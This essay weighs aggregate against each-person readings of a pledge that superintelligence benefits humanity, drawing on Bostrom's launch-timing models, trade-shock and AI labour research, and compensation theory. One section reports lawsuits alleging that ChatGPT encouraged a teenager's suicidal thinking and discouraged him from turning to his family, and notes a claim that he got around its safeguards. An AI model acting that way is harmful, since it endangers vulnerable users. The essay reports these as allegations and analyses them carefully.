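The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate speed. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the best wait gives today's population an average of about 774 more years, compared with 700 if the developer launches immediately. One in five of them would die during the wait, and the rest would then face a 32 per cent chance of being killed. The average is high despite these deaths because the survivors would live very long lives.

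In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Once a system powerful enough to launch exists, researchers can study it directly, so he supposes that progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and slower afterwards. The best plan is then often to reach that stage quickly and pause for a few months or years before full release, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also adds safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The developer then launches sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than on a date fixed in advance.

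Medical progress made without superintelligence would change the advice. If people expected effective anti-ageing treatments within five years, most could wait decades for a safer launch. One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, although they could save the same lives as superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because the rest of the calculation depends on a 40-year life expectancy, which is an estimate of what will happen without superintelligence.

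### The old and the young

Unlike Jones's first model, Bostrom's paper has a section on how people's interests differ. He writes that old, sick, poor or miserable people should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable and secure people. Someone with little time left may not live to see a later, safer launch. Someone whose life is going badly has less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

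He considers whether people in poor countries are an exception, since they are younger on average and might have more years left. He thinks their lower life expectancy outweighs their youth, so they too can expect to die sooner.

A hypothetical example, not one of Bostrom's, shows how much these interests can differ. Suppose a launch has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds 20 years to everyone's life. Someone who has L years left without the launch can expect 0.7 × (L + 20) years with it.

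| Years left without the launch | Expected years with it | Change | Highest risk at which this person doesn't lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.5 | +12.5 | 80% |
| 40 | 42 | +2 | 33% |
| 70 | 63 | −7 | 22% |

The average person gains two years, so the launch passes the aggregate test. But anyone with more than about 47 years left loses in expectation. Suppose there are thirteen people, six with 5 years left and seven with 70. The launch gives each of the six 12.5 more expected years and takes 7 from each of the seven. This raises the average from 40 to 42, although a majority have worse prospects.

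The conflict shrinks if success is worth much more. If it gives everyone 1,400 years of life, even the person with 70 years left gains in expectation at any risk below 95 per cent. A launch with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone would therefore still improve each person's prospects. Whether the developer could call this a benefit to each person depends on whether we judge by prospects or by outcomes.

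People would still disagree about timing. In the earlier case, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, and everyone gets 1,400 years if the launch succeeds, the best wait for the average person was 8.8 years. If each person's yearly risk of death is constant, as Bostrom assumes for the average person, the best wait is zero for someone expected to live 5 more years and about 17 years for someone expected to live 70 more. The person expected to live 5 more years has only about a one in six chance of surviving an 8.8-year wait.

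This also assumes that everyone shares in the success, which another critic of the paper doubted. Suppose the launch adds 40 years to half the population and nothing to the other half. The average gain is still 20 years, so the average person's limit is still 33 per cent. But for the half that gains nothing, any risk is a loss. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country, or people who take part in a successful launch, might gain more than others, but he leaves that question out.

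### Does extra weight for the worse off mean going faster?

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off strengthens the case for an early launch, because the sick and the poor stand to gain most from it. This depends on who counts as worse off when people have lived for different lengths of time. He considers several answers:

- If people are worse off when they have fewer years left, the old get extra weight and the best launch date moves earlier.
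- If people are worse off when they have lived for less time so far, the young get extra weight, which pulls the date later. Bostrom thinks this is a mistake. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let either live to 50, the younger child doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it.
- If people are worse off when their whole lives will be shorter, those two have equal claims. In rich countries the date again moves earlier, since today's children will probably live longer than today's old people.
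- If about 70 years is a full life and further years add little, the date moves much later, because the old have little to gain and the young could lose most of a normal life.

He rejects the last view too. People may lose interest in living past 70 because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, which found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

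His argument for going faster has a gap. He judges who is worse off by how long people would live without the launch, but a failed launch creates a new group of worse-off people, and the worst off among them are children. Suppose that without a launch a 10-year-old has 70 years left and a 75-year-old man has 5, so both would live to 80. A launch with a 30 per cent risk of failure would let both live to 100 if it succeeded. If it failed, the child would die at 10 and the man at 75. The child's expected age at death falls from 80 to 73 and the man's rises to 92.5, so the total rises by 5.5 years.

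Adding up the logarithms of people's ages at death gives extra weight to those whose lives turn out to be short. On this measure, the gamble is as bad for the child as a guaranteed drop in age at death from 80 to about 50, and as good for the man as a guaranteed rise from 80 to about 92, so the launch is now worse than no launch. Priority for the worse off can therefore favour speed or caution, depending on whether it goes to people who would do badly without the launch or to those who would do badly if it fails.

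### Whose consent, and which people

Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* is the sharpest published criticism, though he says Bostrom has influenced his thinking about AI as much as almost anyone. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, he has less to lose from an early launch than most people, but his objections aren't about his own life expectancy.

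Haggstrom is struck that Bostrom, who is well known for stressing the interests of people in the far future, counts only those alive today. He also thinks the calculation leaves out most of what people want. If you asked an ordinary person what risk of being killed in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects she would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent, 20 or even 1. Bostrom does discuss people who care about others, such as a grandmother who would like a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. But he says young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so the two may roughly cancel out. This covers only people who already exist, and Haggstrom cares about future generations as well.

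Haggstrom's other complaint is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom accepts that waiting for every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the example of the thirteen people, if they all voted according to their own life expectancy, the launch would lose by seven votes to six, even though it raises the average.

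In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he wasn't defending concern for existing people alone as the correct view, or as the view he would hold after considering everything. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He added that governments, for all their faults, come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Haggstrom had anticipated something like the first point. He calls Bostrom's statement of scope "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this calculation first.

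I think Bostrom is entitled to study one consideration at a time, as philosophers usually do, but readers can easily overlook this limit. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, introduced the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* (2026) with the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Bostrom himself concludes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy without further argument.

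### What 97 per cent measures

A commenter in the same online discussion raised a more precise objection, based on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The commenter imagined a launch that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Most people would call this a massacre, but it counts as an improvement when years of life are added up. In a group of 100 people with 40 years left each, the total is 4,000 years without the launch and 4,200 years if 97 of them die and three live for 1,400 years.

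Choosing the three survivors at random doesn't help much, even though everybody would gain in expectation. Each person would have a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years, or 42 expected years instead of 40. The commenter thought Bostrom's original gamble was even worse, because it has a 97 per cent chance of leaving nobody, while the three survivors could at least have descendants.

Jones explicitly makes the same assumption. His planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people disagree, and that adopting their view could make the planner more cautious.

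Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, on its stated assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97 per cent. It was never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. It leaves out diminishing returns and the distribution of gains and losses, so he went on to build other models. He also gave two reasons to treat the commenter's lottery differently. First, killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the numbers are identical. Second, the lottery gives everyone an equal chance but leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to anyone who cares about unequal outcomes.

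These are good reasons, but neither is about life expectancy. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress to continue also does more to justify a government's decision not to ban superintelligence than a company's decision to build it, because the company would launch it.

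## When the total rises and some people lose

In Charles Jones's models, nobody loses while others gain. Nick Bostrom mentions unequal gains but leaves them out of his calculations. Economists have measured what some people lost while others gained after earlier upheavals, especially the growth of trade with China and the mechanisation of British industry. The evidence on AI goes back only a few years, but it already suggests that some groups may have lost.

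### Factory towns and cheap imports

From the 1990s, China grew into the world's largest exporter of manufactured goods, and Americans could buy clothes, furniture and electronics for less. *The China Syndrome*, a 2013 paper by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, studied the places where Americans had been making the same goods. It divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and estimated how much Chinese competition each one faced based on the industries it started with, so a town with many furniture factories would face far more than one where most people worked in hospitals.

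Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture, so the three economists used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the rise caused by changes in China. Where imports grew by an extra $1,000 per worker, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. They estimated that Chinese competition accounted for about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

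A year later, with Jae Song, they followed individual workers through Social Security records. They compared people who in 1991 worked in industries that later faced heavy Chinese competition with similar people in industries that faced much less. Over the sixteen years to 2007, the first group earned less in total, by 46 per cent of one year's starting pay. Low-paid workers lost the most, while better-paid workers usually found another employer and lost little.

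The losses also lasted. Growth in Chinese competition levelled off around 2010, but in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, from 2021, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment rates and incomes in the hardest-hit places were still lower in 2019. A later study, *Places versus People*, found that the number of jobs in those places had more than recovered. But this was mainly because people who had been too young to work when the factories closed took jobs in services such as health care and retail, so job counts alone overstate the recovery.

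Comparing places in this way doesn't establish that anybody lost outright, because it leaves out anything that affected every place equally. Suppose cheap imports raise everyone's welfare by 3, while factory closures lower average welfare by 5 in one town and by 1 in another. The first town ends up 2 worse off and the second 2 better off, a gap of 4. If cheap imports had raised everyone's welfare by 6 instead, both towns would have gained, but the gap would still be 4.

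To estimate the general gain, economists need a model of the whole economy. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro published one in 2019 that covers 22 industries, 38 countries and all 50 US states, and accounts for how hard it is for workers to change jobs or move. They estimated that China's growth destroyed about 550,000 US manufacturing jobs but raised average US welfare by about 0.2 per cent. In *Slicing the Pie*, from 2023, Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi also found an average gain, but some groups of workers lost up to four times as much as the average person gained. Autor, Dorn and Hanson concluded that, even on generous estimates of the benefit to shoppers, average real income had fallen in a substantial fraction of local labour markets.

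Galle and his co-authors also found that giving extra weight to poorer groups reduced the overall gain only slightly. But their groups are local labour markets, and the weights apply to each group's average, which hides the largest individual losses. Suppose one person in a town of 100 falls from 50 to 20 and the other 99 rise from 50 to 50.3. The town's average hardly changes, so weighting it hardly changes the overall result. If we instead apply the formula to each person, with e set to 2, the 99 gains are too small to offset the one loss. That would take about 250 people gaining 0.3 each.

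These US averages also leave out people in China, many of whom gained a great deal. A sum over all of humanity would include their gains, so the aggregate case for this trade is much stronger than it looks from the 0.2 per cent figure. But those gains don't help a furniture worker in North Carolina who lost his job at fifty.

### Sixty years of slow wages

Britain's industrial revolution is the usual example of a technology that made almost everyone richer in the end. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 per cent, because most of the gain went to owners of capital. Wages then caught up, growing faster than output per worker between 1840 and 1900. Allen named the slow period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers near its end.

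Historians still disagree about the wage figures. Gregory Clark's series shows faster growth in the early decades than Allen's, but even Allen's shows a small gain for the average worker. Still, sixty years is longer than a working life, so someone who started work in 1785 could have died of old age before wages began to rise quickly. National averages also can't show which people lost, or how they would have fared without the machines.

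The clearest losers were the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home. According to figures the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910, their earnings fell from more than 20 shillings a week around 1805 to six or seven by the early 1830s. Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, but by much less. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers around 1820 and fewer than 50,000 by 1850. Mill owners preferred to hire women and teenagers to run the power looms, so a middle-aged man who wove by hand had little chance of getting that work.

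Power looms were only one cause of the fall in weavers' pay. Pay had already fallen a long way by 1820, when Britain still had only about 14,000 power looms, partly because so many people had learned to weave during the boom years and partly because demand fell after the wars. A weaver could easily have blamed the machines for losses that began before they were common. Economists now disagree about AI's effect on young workers for much the same reason.

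### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

The most detailed evidence on AI and employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. The employees worked at US firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout that period. The economists rank occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with, and divide them into fifths. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and the economists found no evidence of widespread job losses.

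Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If it had grown as fast in the exposed occupations as in the rest, every 100 young workers there would have become 110. Instead they became 89, which is 19 per cent fewer. This gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

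The 19 per cent is a gap between the two groups, not a fall in total employment, which dropped by only about 2 per cent in the age group. Part of the gap may come from people who moved between the groups. A graduate who becomes a care worker because she can't find work as a programmer lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in the others. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but didn't dismiss more of them.

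The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, after adjusting for other possible explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the firms in the sample are larger than average.

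| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

The last figure is small enough, given its margin of error, that it could be due to chance. Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, but this is hard to interpret. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be good at exactly what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

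### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have blamed AI too soon. People who work on a computer can usually work from home, and a language model can usually help with their work, so remote work and AI changed the same jobs within a few years of each other. A firm may be reluctant to hire a beginner who will seldom be in the office with the people who could train her.

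Lambert and Schindler use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they consider AI alone, a large increase in exposure is associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. Remote work alone is associated with a similar fall. When they consider both together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

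The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter article about the paper. That timing supports the paper's argument about remote work. A New York Fed analysis, described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), also pointed to remote work and found that AI didn't explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

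Yet when the payroll study adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. One study tracks the number of young people in exposed jobs up to the middle of 2026, while the other tracks the junior share of new hires up to 2025. Remote work could explain most of the early decline and AI more of the recent widening, though neither study establishes this. When two causes affect nearly the same jobs, any estimate of their separate effects relies on the few jobs where they differ.

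The cause matters because whether a developer keeps its pledge depends on how people would have fared without the technology. If remote work is the reason a 23-year-old can't find her first job, she is still worse off, but not because of AI.

### No spike in graduate unemployment

If AI were keeping graduates out of work, we might expect more of them to be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the monthly survey that the US government uses to measure unemployment. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Because unemployment in this group always rises when students graduate, they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in earlier years.

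Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports that unemployment among young US graduates was 7.3 per cent in summer 2026, within the range from 6.3 per cent in 2022 to 7.8 per cent in 2024. It didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one added nearly two points to the rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase. They did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and jobs that people can do remotely.

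This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but a graduate can lose a career without becoming unemployed, for example by taking a worse job. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, measured each university subject's exposure by the jobs its past graduates had taken, then followed later graduates' employment and earnings. They report that for the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu would count someone who made that move as employed.

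She might also go back to university, which would remove her from Fairlie and Wu's sample. Students who graduated from Texas public universities in exposed subjects in May 2024 were about 8 per cent less likely to have a job in their first year, earned about 5 per cent less if they had one, and were more likely to continue studying, according to Mediafax's *Facultățile care te pot costa jobul*, a Romanian news report. Smith (2026), in the Dallas Fed article *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, concludes that AI has reduced demand for work it can do more efficiently than people. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* finds that fewer young people are going straight from outside the workforce into exposed jobs, which hardly affects the unemployment rate.

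Results from other countries are just as mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports ifo Institute figures for Germany, where full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 14 per cent after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8 per cent. But the article also describes a study by the EU agency Eurofound that found no disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member states. Eurofound grouped occupations by how much people actually use AI in them, and included everyone up to age 29.

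Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, though firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people as other firms. In Canada, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in the jobs AI could most easily replace, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. If AI were the main reason young Canadians struggle to find work, the second fall should be larger.

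### Freelance writers, illustrators and translators

In a 2024 paper, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. AI can affect freelancers quickly because a client can stop hiring them overnight, while a firm can take years to cut its permanent staff. The researchers compared freelancers whose services ChatGPT could most easily provide, such as writing and proofreading, with others on the site, before and after ChatGPT's release. The first group's monthly jobs fell by about 2 per cent relative to the second group's, and their earnings by about 5 per cent. Designers and illustrators saw somewhat larger falls after image generators appeared. A good reputation didn't protect freelancers, and the best may even have lost more.

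*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found a fall of about 21 per cent in clients' job postings for writing and programming. Because the dates are so precise, these studies are better evidence that AI caused the losses than comparisons of whole occupations are. But they cover work on one website over a fairly short time, and a writer who loses clients there might find others elsewhere.

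The technology reached translators earlier. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared about 700 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that there would have been about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023 without machine translation. Most of those jobs were never created, so nobody can identify the people who would have held them.

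Surveys can identify people who lost out directly, though less reliably. In 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, asked its members about generative AI, and 36 per cent of the translators and 26 per cent of the illustrators who replied said they had already lost work to it. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, and they may be wrong about why a client stopped hiring them.

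### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Some of the most serious losses that people attribute to AI occur outside work. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court, saying that ChatGPT had directed him more than a hundred times to seek help and that he had got around its safety measures. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

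An earlier case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personalities. In 2025 a judge allowed most of his mother's claims to go forward. At that stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in a complaint are true and decides only whether they would break the law, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot caused his death. Character.AI and Google, which his mother had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, and the settlement didn't establish the cause either.

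In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. The company warned that the estimate could change because such conversations are rare and difficult to detect.

The figure of 1.2 million counts people in distress whom a good or bad answer could affect. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT harmed them. A little over 1 per cent of American adults report in government surveys that they made a suicide plan in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. Some may have talked to a chatbot because they had nobody else to talk to, and some may be alive because they did.

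Even a perfect experiment might not reveal how many people a chatbot harms. Suppose researchers randomly gave some distressed people access to one, and found 60 deaths per million among them, compared with 100 per million among the rest. The chatbot would have saved a net 40 lives per million. But it might have saved 40 people and harmed nobody, or it might have saved all 100 who would otherwise have died and led to the deaths of 60 others. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these cases, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot.

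This matters a great deal on the each-person reading but hardly at all on the aggregate reading, since there are 40 fewer deaths either way. Transcripts, medical histories and testimony can show what happened in a particular case, and lawsuits are one of the few ways to make a company produce its records. But courts examine only the cases that somebody brings, so lawsuits can't show how common such cases are.

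### Why averages miss these losses

A total or an average can hide a large loss when few people suffer it. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the payroll sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11 per cent fall in employment among young workers in those occupations therefore amounts to at most about 0.6 per cent of all jobs in the sample, while total employment grew by 6 per cent.

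People can also lose by never getting something they would otherwise have had. In a survey that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026, about 3 per cent of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent said AI had helped them get a promotion. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) points out that the study is unfinished and not peer reviewed. Even if its figures are right, a graduate nobody hired has no lost job to report, and a survey of workers excludes her if she has never worked.

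To identify who loses, researchers need records that follow the same people for many years, like the Social Security data on workers who faced Chinese competition. The records have to cover people trying to start a career as well as those who already have one, and be detailed enough to separate occupations, ages and places. Researchers also need a comparison group that the technology barely affected. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Manning and Aguirre on which groups and places are exposed to AI and which could adapt to job loss. Two people equally exposed to AI can lose very different amounts if one has savings and lives in a big city and the other has neither advantage.

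Income records alone would not show some of the worst losses, because people who die drop out of the data. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that US counties more exposed to Chinese competition later had higher rates of suicide and related causes of death, mostly among white men.

### Whether the same people lose again

The argument that losses even out over time depends on their falling on different people each time. In the China shock, they often fell on the same people. Low-paid workers who lost a factory job to Chinese competition tended to find another in manufacturing, where the next wave of imports could reach them too. Similarly, most handloom weavers stayed in the trade while their pay fell for a quarter of a century.

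The pattern is less clear across different shocks. Chinese imports mainly hurt factory workers without degrees, while the strongest signs of harm from AI are among young people in office jobs, many of them graduates. A family could still lose twice, for example if the father's factory closed in 2004 and his daughter trained as a programmer to avoid losing her job too, but the studies above don't link parents to children.

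The payroll data give some evidence on whether the first young people to lose out to AI have caught up. Most people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 were 26 to 30 by June 2026. If they were still missing from exposed jobs, the gap should have moved into that older age group. In the sample of firms that goes back to 2018, employment growth for people aged 26 to 30 was about 5 points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, which could be chance. In the sample that goes back only to 2021, the difference was about 7 points, which probably isn't chance, although it nearly disappears after adjusting for education.

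According to a 2012 study by Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, Canadians who graduated into a typical recession earned about 9 per cent less at first and took about ten years to catch up. They could catch up because the recession ended. Graduates who can't get a first job because of AI may face stronger competition from it each year, and the first of them have been looking for less than four years, which is too short a time to tell whether they will catch up.

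## Paying those who lose

A graduate who can't find a first job because of AI may not be able to wait ten years for her career to recover. If the technology has made other people much richer, they could use part of their gains to help her. A developer could then aim to raise total welfare and rely on transfers to make sure everyone gains. This is the other main attempt to reconcile the two readings. Unlike good prospects, a payment changes how people's lives actually turn out.

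### The compensation test

In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept imported grain expensive. Bread became cheaper and landowners lost income. The economist Nicholas Kaldor asked in 1939 how anyone could call this an improvement without weighing a landowner's loss against a labourer's gain. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that Kaldor thought it was enough to show that the rest of the community could compensate everyone who lost and still be better off. A few months later, Hicks built a general theory on this idea in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939).

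Under their compensation test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain. If the winners do pay, somebody gains and nobody loses, which is called a Pareto improvement.

Hicks wanted to avoid comparing different people's welfare, which he likened to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. The test therefore counts money or goods, and it can conflict with total welfare. Suppose a technology raises a woman's income from $100,000 to $101,000 a year and cuts a man's from $1,000 to $100. She could repay his $900 loss and keep $100, so the change passes the test. But if welfare rises with the logarithm of income, her welfare rises by about 0.01 and his falls by about 2.3, so total welfare falls unless she compensates him.

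Total welfare can also rise when the winners couldn't compensate the losers. If a man on $1,000 gains $1,000 and a woman on $100,000 loses $2,000, total welfare rises by about 0.67, but his gain is too small to cover her loss. A developer that passes the compensation test therefore hasn't necessarily kept its pledge on either reading.

### Whether anyone has to pay

Kaldor thought that whether the landlords should receive any money was "a political question", which economists had no special authority to answer. Hicks agreed that no general principle could settle who deserves compensation, but he was less comfortable leaving the matter there. He wrote that reformers had usually pushed their changes through without paying anybody, so "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with a compensation plan, and to count any harm the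 plan would do to production before approving either.

In a footnote he discussed the "hard-boiled" view that losers deserve nothing because they should have allowed for the risk. He thought this argument was probably decisive when inventions caused the losses. On that view the translator has no claim to compensation, since anybody can foresee that a machine may one day do their job. But a company that promises to benefit all of humanity, unlike an ordinary inventor, has given her some reason to expect more.

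The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, for whom the Pareto improvement is named, had taken a stricter view in 1894. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) report that he thought compensation should count in economic policy only if somebody actually pays it. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, regards Kaldor's test as a test of efficiency, which seems a fair description of what it can do. A developer whose technology passes the test knows that the gains are large enough to compensate everyone who loses, which is useful to know before deciding who will pay.

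### A change and its reversal can both pass

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that a change could pass the test and that undoing the change could pass it too. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, discuss a small example from the philosopher Jules Coleman. With Ann and Ben as the two people, it looks like this:

| | Ann has | Ben has |
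|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 units of wheat | 1 unit of cotton |
| After the change | 1 unit of wheat | 2 units of cotton |

Ann and Ben both prefer one unit of each good to two units of either. The change passes the test because, after it, Ben could give Ann one unit of cotton. She would have one unit of each good, which she prefers to her original two units of wheat, and he would have one unit of cotton, as he did before the change.

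Now suppose they consider going back. Ann would have two units of wheat again and could give one to Ben. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to two units of cotton. Ann would have one unit of wheat left, the same as she had after the change. So going back also passes the test.

The contradiction arises because the test compares every possible way of sharing the new goods with only one way of sharing the old ones. Scitovsky proposed calling a change an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails, which would give no verdict in Ann and Ben's case. The economist Paul Samuelson thought even this was too weak, and that we should compare all the ways of sharing the goods before the change with all the ways of sharing them afterwards.

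Just and colleagues think economists have worried too much about reversals. The problem disappears if the winners actually pay the losers. Just and colleagues also argue that reversals can't arise when a new technology leaves society able to produce everything it could before, provided that people want more of each good as they get richer. Much of AI probably meets the first condition, since a program that drafts contracts doesn't stop lawyers from drafting them. A technology might not meet it if it made something harder to produce, for example if convincing fakes made trustworthy recordings more expensive.

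### About two units from each winner

In the example of the hundred people, the ten who lose from the bold release need 200 units in total to get back to 50 each. If we could move welfare between people without waste, taking about 2.2 units from each of the ninety winners would be enough, and would leave each winner with about 57.8.

The ten would then be no worse off, but the each-person reading requires that they benefit. Taking 3 units from each winner and giving them to the ten would bring everyone to 57, which is better for all hundred people than the 55 they would have under the cautious release. If the winners pay, the two readings can recommend the same release. If they don't, the ten remain at 30, and the test shows only that the readings could have agreed.

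Nobody can transfer welfare directly, and transferring money wastes some of the money. Officials have to assess claims, some payments go to the wrong people, and taxes may discourage work or investment. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, point out that actually paying compensation can be costly. The table shows each winner's welfare after paying, depending on how much of the welfare taken from the winners never reaches the losers.

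| Share wasted | Each winner's level if the losers return to 50 | Each winner's level if the losers rise to 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| 25% | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| 50% | 55.6 | 54.4 |
| 75% | 51.1 | 48.9 |

The winners can repay the losers and still gain as long as less than about 78 per cent goes to waste. But everyone does better than under the cautious release only if the waste is below about 44 per cent. A developer that chooses the bold release because somebody can compensate the losers later should therefore have some idea of how efficiently that will happen. (Waste of money and waste of welfare can differ. If the losers are much poorer than the winners, each dollar may do more good after the transfer, which makes up for some of the dollars lost on the way.)

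It also matters who receives the payments. Suppose a government took all 900 units the winners had gained and shared them equally among all hundred people, 9 units each. The winners would have 59 and the losers 39, still 11 short of the 50 they would have had without the technology. A universal payment may be worth having for other reasons, but it is a poor way to compensate a concentrated loss because it also goes to people who lost nothing.

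### Losses that money may not repair

Full compensation means paying someone enough to make them as well off as before. No payment can do this for a person who has died. The company can pay her family, and it probably should, but they are different people with losses of their own. If the technology kills even one of the hundred, the other ninety-nine can't make the result a Pareto improvement by paying afterwards, however much they have gained.

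It is less clear whether money can make up for losing a vocation. Suppose the company paid the translator her old income for the rest of her life. She might be delighted, or she might miss the work, the clients and the feeling of being good at something difficult.

The value she puts on her loss also depends on how we ask. The most she would pay to keep her work depends on what she has, and might be $30,000. The least she would accept to give it up might be $500,000, or she might refuse any sum. Feldman notes that economists have a measure for each question and that the two measures generally differ. To compensate her in full, the company needs to know the least she would accept. If it offers her only $30,000, she is still worse off.

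### What American workers received

The United States has had a programme for this purpose. Trade Adjustment Assistance helps people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). It mainly pays for retraining and help with finding work, and gives workers an income while they train.
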